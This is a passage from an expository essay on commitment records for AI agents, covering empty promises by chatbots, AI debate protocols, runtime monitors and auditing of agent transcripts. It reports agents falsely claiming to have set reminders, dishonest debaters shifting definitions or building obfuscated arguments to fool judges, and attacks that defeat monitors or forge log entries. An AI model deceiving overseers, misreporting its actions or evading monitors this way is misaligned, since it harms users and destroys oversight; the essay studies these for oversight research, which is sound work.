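A program can record a promise word for word and still mislead the creditor. If a chatbot without a scheduler writes "I'll remind you tomorrow", the user may rely on the reminder, but the chatbot won't run again until the user writes. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) define an empty commitment as a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry out, and they distinguish three kinds of failure.

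| Failure | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | "I'll email you the summary" | An email tool |
| Temporal | "I'll remind you tomorrow" | A way to run tomorrow |
| Agentive | "A colleague will call you back" | A way to delegate work to the colleague |

They also count two related failures. An agent may promise a reminder but not call the scheduler it has, or it may say it has set a reminder when it hasn't. An auditor can detect all of these failures from a single turn and a list of the agent's tools, without waiting for the deadline.

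The benchmark contains 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." Models answered them with no tools, with basic tools that can't act later, and with those tools plus a scheduler, a memory or a ticketing system. Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of responses when they had no tools and no description of their runtime. A scheduler reduced this to 14.8%. Without tools, GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of responses, but it also judged its own answers.

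Agentive failures are a particular problem for customer-support agents. When open-weight models without tools played a support agent, 27.3% of their commitments were promises on behalf of colleagues, compared with 1.3% when they played a general assistant. As with a promise that begins "we", the assistant is the only debtor unless the colleagues authorized the promise.

To detect these failures, Tang and colleagues use a model to extract promises without showing it which tools the agent has. Fixed rules then check most of the promises against the tools, and a model judges the rest of the reply. They compared the results with 400 human labels. The annotators agreed with 69% of the checker's failure flags (precision), and the checker caught 92% of the failures they found (recall). If every disputed flag were a false alarm, the open-weight models' failure rate would still be at least 31.5%.

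The extraction step is more relevant to a commitment record. When it found a promise in a response, the annotators agreed 94% of the time, but it found only 69% of the responses that contained one. A record built this way would omit many promises, though few of its entries would be errors.

The precision also depends heavily on the kind of text. Tang and colleagues sampled 49,368 replies from real chat logs of 2023 and 2024. They ran the same method on the 6,569 that contained wording typical of promises or of claims to have done something, and on 1,994 of the others chosen at random. They checked 49 replies that the method had flagged as containing empty commitments, and only seven did, a precision of 14.3%. Most of the other 42 contained promises inside a story or email that the user had asked for, or descriptions of what the model was about to do in the same reply. An agent that drafts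 letters for people needs a labeller that can tell the agent's own promises from those it writes for others.

They tried three ways to prevent the failures. The table gives changes in percentage points for the open-weight models. An over-refusal is a refusal to do something the agent could have done.

| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Over-refusals with a scheduler |
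|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model when it runs and what it can remember | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Also instruct it to call the right tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and rewrite those flagged | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting works best, but it requires a check on every reply and another model call for each one flagged. It also removes the promise without setting the reminder. The builder of a commitment record could run the same check on each incoming promise and mark the entry "no means of performance found". Deleting the promise would be a mistake, because the agent did make it and the creditor may already be relying on it.

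### Repairing the record and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to ask the speaker. The program could ask the migration agent, "I have recorded that you accept the log is clean but ask why that is enough. Is that right?" If the labeller is 95% accurate and confirmation corrects nine errors in ten without adding any, accuracy per move rises to 99.5%, and the chance of a 40-move record with no errors rises from 13% to 82%.

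Confirming every move would take up to 80 extra messages, because each move needs a question and an answer. It would also let the speaker change its position and call the change a correction. The program should therefore keep the original wording beside the confirmed entry and treat a change of position as a retraction. Confirming an entry only before somebody relies on it, for example before the migration agent wipes the old server, would take fewer messages.

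The program could also ask only when the labeller is unsure. On three test sets where Jev fell short of the published method, Šuppa and Kopčan found that it usually matched that method if it answered only the items it was most confident about. But it skipped 13% to 59% of the items, and in a commitment record somebody would have to resolve those. Asking only when the labeller is unsure also wouldn't catch the mistakes it makes confidently.

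A second labelling model helps less than one might expect, because different models tend to make similar mistakes. Šuppa and Kopčan had attributed some of Jev's errors to unstated conventions. When they sent the same questions to models from three other vendors, all three also fell short in those cases. Agents that keep their own ledgers do not need a separate labeller, but their entries need the same checks.

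Teaching the labeller the conventions works better. Adding sentences that state them raised Jev's scores by an average of 2.5 points. With 500 labelled training examples and a separate validation set, searching for better questions and calibrating the results closed a median 72% of the gap to the published methods. Each search cost a median of $1.66 in computing. Fine-tuning an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on the same examples closed 97%. For a commitment record, paying people to label the examples would probably cost more than the computing, since they first have to agree on what "fair enough" means.

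## Using commitment records in AI debate

Commitment records can also help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two such systems argue before a judge. Suppose a company asks whether it can safely wipe its old server, and nobody has time to read the logs. Two AI debaters each give an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information.

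Training rewards each debater for winning. Irving and colleagues hope this will make the debaters honest, because they think "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say experiments are needed to find out whether this holds in a particular setting.

### Debate as a dialogue system

| Part of a dialogue system | In AI debate |
|---|---|
| Topic | A question and the debaters' answers to it |
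| Moves | Answers, supporting statements and objections |
| Turn-taking | The debaters alternate up to a fixed limit |
| Record | The transcript, with each debater's answer as its main commitment |
| Outcome | A third party, the judge, picks the winner |

The last row shows the main difference from what Prakken calls pure persuasion, in which the participants' own commitments decide who wins. When a judge decides, a debater can lose without conceding anything, or concede a minor point and still win. In the original proposal, both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend an answer it thinks is false.

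A debater still has to stick to its answer. In one example, two debaters recommend holidays in Alaska and Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the Alaska debater had switched to Hawaii, it would have lost, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. This rule makes debate closer to Walton and Krabbe's rigorous dialogue than to their permissive one. Irving and colleagues accept that the rule would be unnatural between people who are learning from each other. They intend it for fully trained debaters, which should open with their best argument.

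Silence can also count as a commitment. In a game for human players, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. Each debater may reveal one pixel. If one states the colour of a pixel and the other doesn't reveal it, Irving and colleagues treat that as admitting the statement is true. Treating silence as consent is more justified here than in most cases, because the silent debater had a guaranteed way to expose a lie.

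### Why debaters have to keep to their answers

A debate can be much shorter than the argument it tests. Suppose a debater claims there are 169 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are 168. The debater must also give a count for each half of the range, say 95 up to 500 and 74 above. The judge checks that these add up to 169. The opponent knows that the upper half contains only 73, so the debate continues with that half. After about ten steps, only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

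Irving and colleagues use this kind of example to show what debate could achieve in theory. A judge who can only check short proofs could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The result assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power.

It also depends on the debater not changing its figures. If the debater could change 74 to 73 after the opponent chose the upper half, its claim about that half would become true. The halves would no longer add up to 169, but a judge who looked only at the current step wouldn't notice.

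Irving and colleagues measured the effect of requiring a fixed answer in a small experiment with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Two programs were shown a digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a neural network that received only those pixels. The honest program argued for the true digit, and the other tried to mislead the judge. In one version, the dishonest program had to name a false digit at the start. In the other, it won if the judge chose any wrong digit. The table shows how often the honest program won.

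| Pixels revealed | Liar may adapt its answer | Liar names its answer first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The judge chooses wrongly whenever some false digit looks more likely than the true one, so the two versions differ only in when the liar has to settle on a digit. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of a commitment rule, and that effect is large. But the case is very simple, with one commitment per debater and no language.

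### A contradiction across two branches

In ordinary language, a debater can keep using the same words while changing what they mean. Suppose the Yes debater argues that the server is safe to wipe because (1) the backup contains every customer record and (2) the new server can read the backup. There are two backup files. Monday's contains every record, but the new server can't read it. The new server can read Tuesday's, but some records are missing from it.

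| Claim the No debater challenges | What the Yes debater says "the backup" means | Is the claim then true? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The backup contains every customer record | Monday's file | Yes |
| 2. The new server can read the backup | Tuesday's file | Yes |

We can see the contradiction only by comparing the rows. But the debate follows only one branch, so the transcript contains one definition and the Yes debater's commitment store looks consistent.

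Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) described a remedy called cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which doesn't know which branch the debate has taken, and quote its answers to the judge.

Here the No debater asks the copy which file it means, then challenges claim 2 if the answer is Monday's or claim 1 if it is Tuesday's. If the Yes debater later uses the other meaning, the No debater can show the judge both answers. Answering at random doesn't help the Yes debater much, because the No debater can question several copies. If each copy picks a file by chance, five copies will all agree only one time in 16.

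In an example this small, the No debater could ask for a definition before choosing a branch. Cross-examination is more useful when an argument contains too many vague terms for the judge to read a definition of each. In theory, it expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems with exponentially long proofs.

To use this rule, a commitment record has to treat the copy's answer as the debater's own and date it to the original statement. For a language model, a copy is the same model with the transcript cut off at that point, provided the operator keeps the exact version and settings. An honest model may still word its answers differently each time, so the program should compare their meaning and let the judge decide whether a difference matters.

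Human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and Christiano used two substitutes when they tested debate with people. When an answer surprised the opponent, the debate could go back to the original statement so that the opponent could choose again. Alternatively, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement answered the question. This gave debaters a reason to write down what they meant.

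### Consistent arguments that are still false

In the prime-counting example, the opponent knew which half was wrong. But Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose mistake neither side can locate. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number that nobody has managed to factor. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can pick a number X and argue that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but a debater who could always tell which one would be able to factor RSA-2048. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range again and makes the same argument about each part.

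A commitment record can't expose this. "No factor below X" and "no factor above X" don't contradict each other, and the dishonest debater can answer every cross-examination question consistently. The record accurately shows that the debater is committed to both claims, one of which is false.

Checking steps at random doesn't help much either. If an argument has 1,024 steps and one mistake, and each debate examines a single step, it would take about 710 debates to have an even chance of finding the mistake. The dishonest debater can also claim that the honest proof has a mistake somewhere. The judge then sees two long arguments in which nearly every checked step is correct.

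Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through the RSA example, because the proof behind the quick test is much simpler than a search for factors. But they believe a dishonest debater could build such arguments for all the physics problems they were studying, and those arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. Their general recipe works in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, the debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and claims both A and "if A then F". Exactly one of these claims is false, because the conditional is false if A is true and counts as true if A is false. The debater can then split each claim the same way, as often as it likes.

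The theoretical results about PSPACE and NEXP avoid this problem because they assume debaters with unlimited computing power. For realistic debaters, Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for mistakes, or robust enough that a few mistakes wouldn't overturn it.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a protocol in which the opponent doesn't have to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, gives an answer and breaks it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true. A debate runs as follows:

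1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer to the question is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too low, about right or too high, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The system draws one combination at random using those probabilities, and works out whether it makes the original claim true.
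5. The prover gains or loses points according to whether it predicted the direction of the estimator's error. It then picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2.

In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities. The prover's reward in round k is

rᵏ · a · (m − p)

where p is the estimator's earlier probability, and m is 1 if the drawn combination makes the claim true and 0 if it doesn't. The prover's prediction a is 1 for "too low", 0 for "about right" and −1 for "too high". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Since r is less than 1 and k counts down to 0, the stakes rise each round.

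Suppose the server is safe to wipe, but the estimator puts the probability at only 20%. The prover says this is too low and gives two subclaims, that the backup is complete and that the new server can read it. If the estimator treats the subclaims as independent and gives each a 90% probability, the probability that both are true is 81%. The prover can expect to gain rᵏ × (0.81 − 0.20), or 0.61 rᵏ. The estimator's probabilities are commitments, and the prover earns points by showing that they are inconsistent.

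The estimator could avoid this loss by doubting the subclaims too. The prover would then keep following whichever estimate was furthest from the truth until they reached the last claim, which a human judges and where the stakes are highest.

The protocol also removes the advantage of hiding a mistake. Suppose both debaters know that a number isn't prime, and the prover splits the range where its smallest factor must lie into ten parts and claims that none of them contains a factor. The estimator doesn't know which claim is false, so it gives each a 90% chance of being true but says that they can't all be true. If the prover picks a part with no factor, the estimate is wrong by only ten percentage points. If it splits that part into ten again, each new estimate is off by about one point. The prover can gain little from errors that small. A store that kept only the ten separate probabilities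 would misrepresent the estimator's position, so the record has to include the whole joint distribution.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees for a debate of depth d. An honest prover can expect at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ points on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does. Against any prover, some estimator that needs only moderately more computation can hold its average reward to at most

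(share of questions answered correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a margin of error. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, honesty earns at least 1/256, or 0.0039. A prover that is right 60% of the time can be held to 0.0023 plus η. If training works, the prover therefore learns to answer correctly.

The number ρ measures how fragile an argument is. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of differing from the truth, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has ρ = 10, but a claim that most studies support a drug has ρ = 4 if two thirds of them do, however many studies there are. The guarantee for honest provers requires an argument with a suitably low ρ, while the guarantee against dishonest provers holds without one, so when every available argument is fragile, the protocol rejects true answers instead of accepting false ones. That is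 a sensible way to fail, but the need for a low ρ may rule out long mathematical proofs, for which Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proof-checking software.

The other assumptions are demanding too. The honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim in its argument, and the human judgements at the end must be correct. The guarantees hold on average over many questions, so they don't ensure the right verdict in any particular debate. The proof shows that a good estimator exists but gives no practical way to build one, because the construction needs the true answers. Its size grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. For two subclaims that factor is 64, and for ten it is about a billion.

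There are no experiments yet. An earlier version also had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined a fragile argument. Three researchers who joined as authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the new proof.

### What recent experiments compare

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether debate helps the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate made human judges more accurate. With weighted votes from several people, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Weaker language models didn't improve comparably in most settings, and debate sometimes made them less accurate. Adding more of these judges didn't significantly help.

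*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result for weak judges, on tasks with verifiable answers. One model proposes an answer, and a critic decides whether to agree with it. The experiment compares this with showing the judge only the answer, and with consultancy, in which a single model advises the judge. Letting the critic agree makes its moves more informative, because if a critic has to oppose every answer, its objections don't show whether it found anything wrong.

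Neither of these comparisons separates the effect of holding debaters to earlier answers from the effect of having an opponent. The MNIST experiment does, but its debaters only revealed pixels. An earlier study with human debaters, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), used free text, quoted evidence and questions from the judge. It points out that a judge can't always determine whether a debater has lied. With a commitment record, the judge could at least check whether the debater has contradicted an earlier answer.

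### PERSUASIO and winning by concession

The debate platform PERSUASIO keeps a full commitment record and determines the winner from the debaters' own commitments. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* describes 192 debates on the platform, all about government intervention in British healthcare, immigration and welfare. Models debated each other in 144, people debated models in 36, and people debated each other in 12.

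The 22 debaters were 13 computer science students and nine AI systems. GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium each debated alone, as a team of specialised agents, and as a team that could also retrieve example arguments. The platform labels each sentence as one of Prakken's six moves and updates the commitment stores. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting its own. If neither happens within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a person is involved, the debate is a draw.

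The researchers also asked 3,234 people to compare debaters. Each person saw three pairs of four-turn excerpts, which gave 9,702 judgements. The two excerpts in a pair came from different debates, and the judges chose the speaker who argued more persuasively, so they weren't deciding who had won a debate.

The researchers then ranked the debaters once by these judgements and once by the formal results. The table shows some of the largest differences between the two rankings, along with one debater that ranked high in both.

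| Debater | Rank by perceived persuasiveness | Rank by formal results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o team with retrieval | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3 team with retrieval | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o alone | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral Medium alone | 8 | 2 |
| Human 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Human 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Human 9 | 22 | 10 |

All nine model versions ranked above every human in perceived persuasiveness. In the formal ranking, a human came first and humans took five of the top ten places. The two rankings put 38% of pairs of debaters in opposite orders. Individual judges often disagreed, but the overall persuasiveness ranking was similar across age groups, sexes and political leanings. Right-leaning judges came somewhat closer to the formal ranking, though the researchers warn that this group was small.

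They conclude that the models argue fluently but less logically than they appear to. That may be true, but the formal ranking is weak evidence for it, because a model lost only when it judged that it had conceded or retracted its opening claim. No independent judge checked whether its position had really failed. The researchers acknowledge that some models may concede more readily than others.

Under this rule, a debater that never concedes can't lose. A draw counts as half a win for each side, so such a debater would score at least half a win per debate, however bad its arguments were. A debater that honestly gives up a refuted claim takes a full loss. The instructions to the models may have strengthened the incentive not to concede, because they ranked conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves.

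The labels are another source of error. The researchers tested three models on 60 sentences, with about ten for each type of move. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels, averaged between 0.60 and 0.62 across the six types, and around a third of the sentences got the wrong label. Many of the errors came from confusing challenges with questions, and leaving out challenges raised GPT-4o's score to between 0.76 and 0.78. That confusion is mostly harmless, but wrongly labeling a sentence as a concession of the opponent's opening claim ends the debate.

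The formal results also come from an incomplete set of pairings. Mistral Medium never faced a human, for example, so its second place is hard to compare with the students' results. The researchers ran no significance tests on the rankings. The ranking is also weak evidence of how current models would do, because the GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and the Mistral version from May 2025.

A neutral adjudicator, which the researchers suggest for future work, would stop debaters from avoiding defeat by refusing to concede. Another option is Prakken's reply tree, in which an unanswered objection counts against a claim whether or not anyone concedes. But an adjudicator may prefer the more polished speaker, and a false claim may win under a reply tree because the opponent missed the right objection.

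For oversight, it is probably best to let a judge decide the debate using both the transcript and the commitment record. The record should show each debater's definitions, concessions, contradictions and unanswered objections. The judge can treat a concession as evidence without letting it settle the result. This is particularly important when both debaters are copies of the same model, since they may agree because they share a mistake. Researchers could test the record's value by giving two groups of judges the same transcripts and only one group the record.

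## Checking the rules before use and the transcript afterwards

A builder can check the rules before any agent uses them, each move as it arrives, and the whole transcript once the agents have finished. The builder asks a different question about the storage agent's promise to provide disk space at each point.

| Check | Question about the promise | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol, before use | Will the storage agent always have a way to provide the space? | The rules |
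| Moves, as they happen | May this speaker release the promise? | The rules and the dialogue so far |
| Transcript, afterwards | Did the storage agent provide the space on time? | The rules and a complete record |

### What a builder can prove in advance

The most basic property to prove is that every dialogue ends. Prakken warns that a protocol can allow endless "why?" questions. Every reason introduces a premise that the other side may challenge, and every challenge allows a new reason, so there is always a legal move. Monitoring won't help, because no agent breaks a rule.

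If the agents have only N propositions to argue about, and nobody may challenge the same one twice, each agent can make at most N challenges. But they can still go round in circles by claiming and retracting the same thing ("yes it is", "no it isn't"). Artikis, Sergot and Pitt (2006), in *An Executable Specification of a Formal Argumentation Protocol*, avoid both problems with a clock and a limit on turns. Their protocol comes from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, by way of a logical reconstruction by Gerhard Brewka. A proponent and an opponent argue, and a determiner declares the winner. In the experiments, each side has three turns of at most two moves, and a timeout ends each turn. The determiner then has up to two moves before the final timeout. The longest possible dialogue therefore has

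3 × 2 × (2 + 1) + (2 + 1) = 21 steps.

Such a limit also makes other proofs possible, because a program can search every dialogue up to that length. Artikis and colleagues used a tool called the Causal Calculator to check whether a participant could exceed its allowance of objectionable moves, such as claims made out of turn, without being sanctioned. It found no such dialogue within 21 steps, the maximum length, so this can't happen. The proof covers only the chosen limits and two propositions, so a builder who changes them has to run the search again.

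A turn limit guarantees that a dispute ends, but not that the parties agree. If time runs out while the proponent still accepts the topic and the opponent doesn't, the determiner may choose either side. Artikis and colleagues prove that the result is "fair" exactly when the determiner has no outstanding obligation to declare a winner at the end. This is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because they count any result as fair if the dispute is unresolved.

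A builder also wants to know whether the agents can reach the outcome the protocol is for. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) describes Tango, a program that checks information protocols like those behind *Azorus* and *Ahoy* for liveness and safety. A protocol is live if every partial run can still reach completion, and safe if no run can give the same piece of information two values.

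The example is a purchase with three messages. After the buyer's request, the buyer may pay and the seller may ship, in either order or at the same time. Even this small protocol has 12 complete orderings of sending and receiving, which Tango reduces to one for the check. In a deliberately faulty version, the seller's shipment message sets "paid" instead of "status". No message can then set "status", so the purchase can never be complete. The buyer and the seller can also both set "paid". Tango returns a sequence of messages that demonstrates each fault, so the builder knows where to look.

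Liveness means only that the agents can finish. A purchase in which each side waits for the other to go first would pass a liveness check, because either side could go first.

The equivalent test for a promise checks whether every reachable state in which the promise is in force has some continuation that satisfies it. The test would fail if the seller in the faulty protocol had promised to set "status". A stricter test checks whether the debtor can satisfy the promise whatever the others do. Suppose the storage agent promises to obtain a receipt signed by the migration agent. Some continuation satisfies this promise, but the storage agent can't make the migration agent sign. A builder who attaches penalties to broken promises should use the stricter test, or make the other party's cooperation a condition of the promise.

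### Promises that the parties can't check

Even if a debtor can keep a promise, the parties may be unable to tell whether it has. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2015), in *Composing and Verifying Commitment-Based Multiagent Protocols*, compare two sales. When a client buys goods over the counter, both parties see the payment and the handover. When the shopkeeper promises home delivery, the client sees the courier hand over the goods but the shopkeeper doesn't, so only the client knows that the promise has been kept.

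Each half of the second sale works on its own. The client and the shopkeeper both see the payment, and the client and the courier both see the delivery. The problem appears only when someone joins the two halves. Baldoni and colleagues prove that two protocols can each let their participants verify compliance while the combined protocol doesn't. A builder who assembles a large protocol from tested parts therefore has to test the whole protocol too.

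Their repair uses an algorithm to add a message for each event that matters to a promise but that some participant can't see. In each message, an observer claims that the event occurred. The courier reports the delivery, and everyone agrees in advance to treat that report as equivalent to seeing the delivery. The report is a dialectical commitment, so the courier is accountable if it is false.

This makes the promise checkable by weakening what counts as keeping it. A promise now counts as satisfied when its creditor accepts that it is, even if the debtor has done nothing. That is probably unavoidable when agents rely on outside services, but the record should show whether the creditor saw the promise satisfied or the courier reported it, so that an auditor knows whose word the entry depends on.

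### Checking moves as they happen

A monitor can reject an illegal message before it takes effect. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that applies rules about the order of actions while the model is generating its output, and reports 100% conformance across several benchmarks. That figure covers only the rules that somebody wrote down. A monitor also cannot block an omission. If the storage agent never provides the space, the monitor can only raise an alarm when the deadline passes.

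The alarm itself may be wrong because, as Chopra and colleagues point out, a seller waiting for a payment message can't tell whether it is late or the buyer never sent it. They let programmers give the seller a reminder policy, such as one reminder a day for up to five days.

Monitors also depend on what the system logs. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded agent runs through an established monitoring program called MonPoly. They wrote five rules, each requiring an approval before a certain kind of risky action. The rule for destructive actions is

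□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

where □ means "always" and ◆ means "at some earlier point". A rule that nobody may drop a promise without an earlier valid release would have the same form.

In recordings of GPT-4o, the rules fired in 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). In banking tasks, they fired in 97.4% of successful attacks but also in 79.2% of harmless runs. The logs contained no approvals, so the monitor couldn't distinguish a transfer the user had approved from a theft, and a list of suspicious keywords would have worked just as well. Kekatos and colleagues attribute this failure to the recordings rather than the logic. That seems right for these five rules, since no logic could recover the missing approvals from the logs.

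In 52.4% of the attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful action, early enough that the monitor could have helped. In another 17.7%, a rule first fired at that action. These are replays, so they don't show how an agent would behave after a monitor blocked it.

When agents write free text, a monitor also needs a labeller to translate their messages into simple propositions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, describes TemporalGuard, which does this first and then checks rules about what came earlier in the conversation. Any labelling error carries over into the result.

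### The audit, step by step

An agent can produce a good result without following the procedure. *AgentLTL* (2026) gives the example of two runs in which an agent answers the same question about some code. The answers are identical, and only the transcript shows that the agent never retrieved anything in one of the runs.

To audit a commitment record, the auditor needs the protocol, the policy on releases and the transcript with its times. The audit then has seven steps:

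1. Replay the moves. Start with empty stores and take the moves in order.
2. Rebuild every store. Apply each move's effect rule, and open an entry for each promise.
3. Flag illegal moves. Compare each move with those the protocol allowed at that point, before applying its effect.
4. Test consistency. After each move, check the speaker's store together with the shared context.
5. List unanswered challenges. Include every challenge whose deadline passed without a reason or a retraction.
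6. List promises by final state, such as satisfied, expired, violated, cancelled or released.
7. Check each release for standing. If the person who released the promise had no standing, put the promise back in force and repeat step 6 for it.

The fourth step can be slow for large stores in a rich language, but it is fast if the store contains only Horn clauses.

Researchers have already automated much of the replay. In *On Formalising Dialogue Systems for Argumentation in Event Calculus*, Bodenstaff, Prakken and Vreeswijk turned Prakken's 2005 framework into a program. In the event calculus, a logic of events and their effects, an entry is in a store at time t if an earlier move added it and no move since then has removed it. The program can therefore work out any store from a list of moves. Artikis and colleagues found that an event calculus program could do this efficiently, whereas the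 Causal Calculator was too slow to use during a dialogue.

The protocol has to define what an illegal move does, or two careful auditors may rebuild different stores from the same transcript. In Bodenstaff and colleagues' version, an illegal move uses up a unit of time and changes nothing else. In Artikis and colleagues' protocol, a move made out of turn takes effect unless another participant objects before the next move. If an agent concedes a point out of turn and nobody objects, the concession enters its store under the second rule but not the first.

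### A worked audit

The backup, migration and storage agents share a channel. Any of them may speak at any time and reply to any earlier move by another agent, and silence has no effect. An agent whose claim is challenged must give a reason or retract within 30 minutes. An agent whose store becomes inconsistent has the same time to retract something. Anyone may send a release message, but it takes effect only if the sender has standing. Under the company's backup policy, which nobody may dispute, a backup with a failed file is not complete.

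| Move | Time | Speaker | What the speaker does | Change to the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:00 | Backup agent | Claims that the backup is complete | Adds "complete" |
| 2 | 9:02 | Migration agent | Asks why | None |
| 3 | 9:04 | Backup agent | Gives a reason: the log shows no errors | Adds "log clean" |
| 4 | 9:05 | Migration agent | Concedes that the log shows no errors | Adds "log clean" (conceded) |
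| 5 | 9:10 | Storage agent | Promises the migration agent disk space by 11:00 | Opens promise A |
| 6 | 9:15 | Storage agent | Claims that the new server can read the backup | Adds "readable" |
| 7 | 9:17 | Migration agent | Asks why | None |
| 8 | 9:20 | Backup agent | Promises the migration agent a list of files by 10:00 | Opens promise B |
| 9 | 9:40 | Backup agent | Sends the list | Satisfies promise B |
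| 10 | 9:45 | Backup agent | Claims that two files failed to copy | Adds "two files failed" |
| 11 | 9:50 | Backup agent | Tells the storage agent not to bother with the space | None, unless it has standing |
| 12 | 9:52 | Storage agent | Agrees, and marks promise A as released | Shows promise A as released |

Nobody says anything more before the record closes at noon, and the storage agent never provides the space. Replaying the moves gives these stores:

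- Backup agent: complete, log clean, two files failed
- Migration agent: log clean (conceded)
- Storage agent: readable

The rest of the audit produces this table.

| Step | Finding | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Legality | Every move was legal | 1–12 | No breach |
| 4. Consistency | Under the policy, "complete" and "two files failed" can't both be true | 1, 10 | Breach by the backup agent at 10:15 |
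| 5. Challenges | The backup agent answered the challenge to "complete" | 2, 3 | No breach |
| 5. Challenges | Nobody answered the challenge to "readable" | 6, 7 | Breach by the storage agent at 9:47 |
| 6. Promises | The backup agent sent the list on time | 8, 9 | Promise B satisfied |
| 6. Promises | The storage agent marked the space promise as released | 5, 11, 12 | Promise A released, subject to step 7 |
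| 7. Standing | The backup agent was not the creditor, and neither the creditor nor the policy had authorized it | 5, 11 | Release void; storage agent violated promise A at 11:00 |

The exchange contains three faults, but the legality check finds none of them because it tests only whether each message is legal. Two agents failed to do something they owed, and one sent a release that it was allowed to send but that had no effect.

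The backup agent may have contradicted itself honestly, discovering the failed files at 9:44 and reporting them a minute later. But it committed a breach by leaving its earlier claim of "complete" on the record, where the migration agent could still rely on it. Retracting that claim would have avoided the breach.

An auditor who stopped at step 6 would report that the space promise had ended properly. A monitor that checked standing at 9:50 would have been more useful than either, because the storage agent still had 70 minutes to provide the space.

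### What makes the record trustworthy

The audit is unreliable if the agents can rewrite the transcript. For example, the storage agent could clear itself by inserting a line at 9:49 in which the migration agent names the backup agent as its delegate, because step 7 would then find a valid release.

Digital signatures prevent this particular forgery. Each agent signs its own entries with a secret key, so the storage agent can't write one in the migration agent's name. It might still delete an entry. To make deletions visible, the program can add to each entry a short fingerprint, called a hash, computed from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

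hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Changing or removing an earlier entry then changes every later fingerprint. Whoever keeps the record could recompute them all, so the other agents should regularly save the latest fingerprint. None of this proves that an agent entered everything it should have.

The record also needs times from a clock that the parties have agreed on. If the space is ready at 10:59 by the storage agent's clock and 11:01 by the record keeper's, the result depends on which clock the protocol names. An auditor couldn't settle even an easy case from many existing logs. The three collections of agent runs that Kekatos and colleagues examined rarely include approvals and never include times, so an auditor couldn't apply any of the worked example's deadlines to them.

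An entry can also have the right author and time but contain text that somebody else planted. Kekatos and colleagues tested a check on where the information behind an action came from. A single planted line defeated a simple version of the check in 94% to 99% of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying each piece of information to the lookup that produced it stopped this attack, and did not make the check miss more attacks or flag more harmless runs. Linking each release to a message from someone with standing, as with the meeting room, gives similar protection.

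### One central record or several local ones

Many systems have no shared record, and each agent knows only the messages it has sent and received. Suppose the storage agent provides the space, but its message saying so takes ten minutes to arrive.

| Time | Storage agent's record | Migration agent's record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:55 | Space ready; message sent | No message |
| 11:00 | Promise satisfied | Promise apparently violated |
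| 11:05 | No change | Message received, dated 10:55 |

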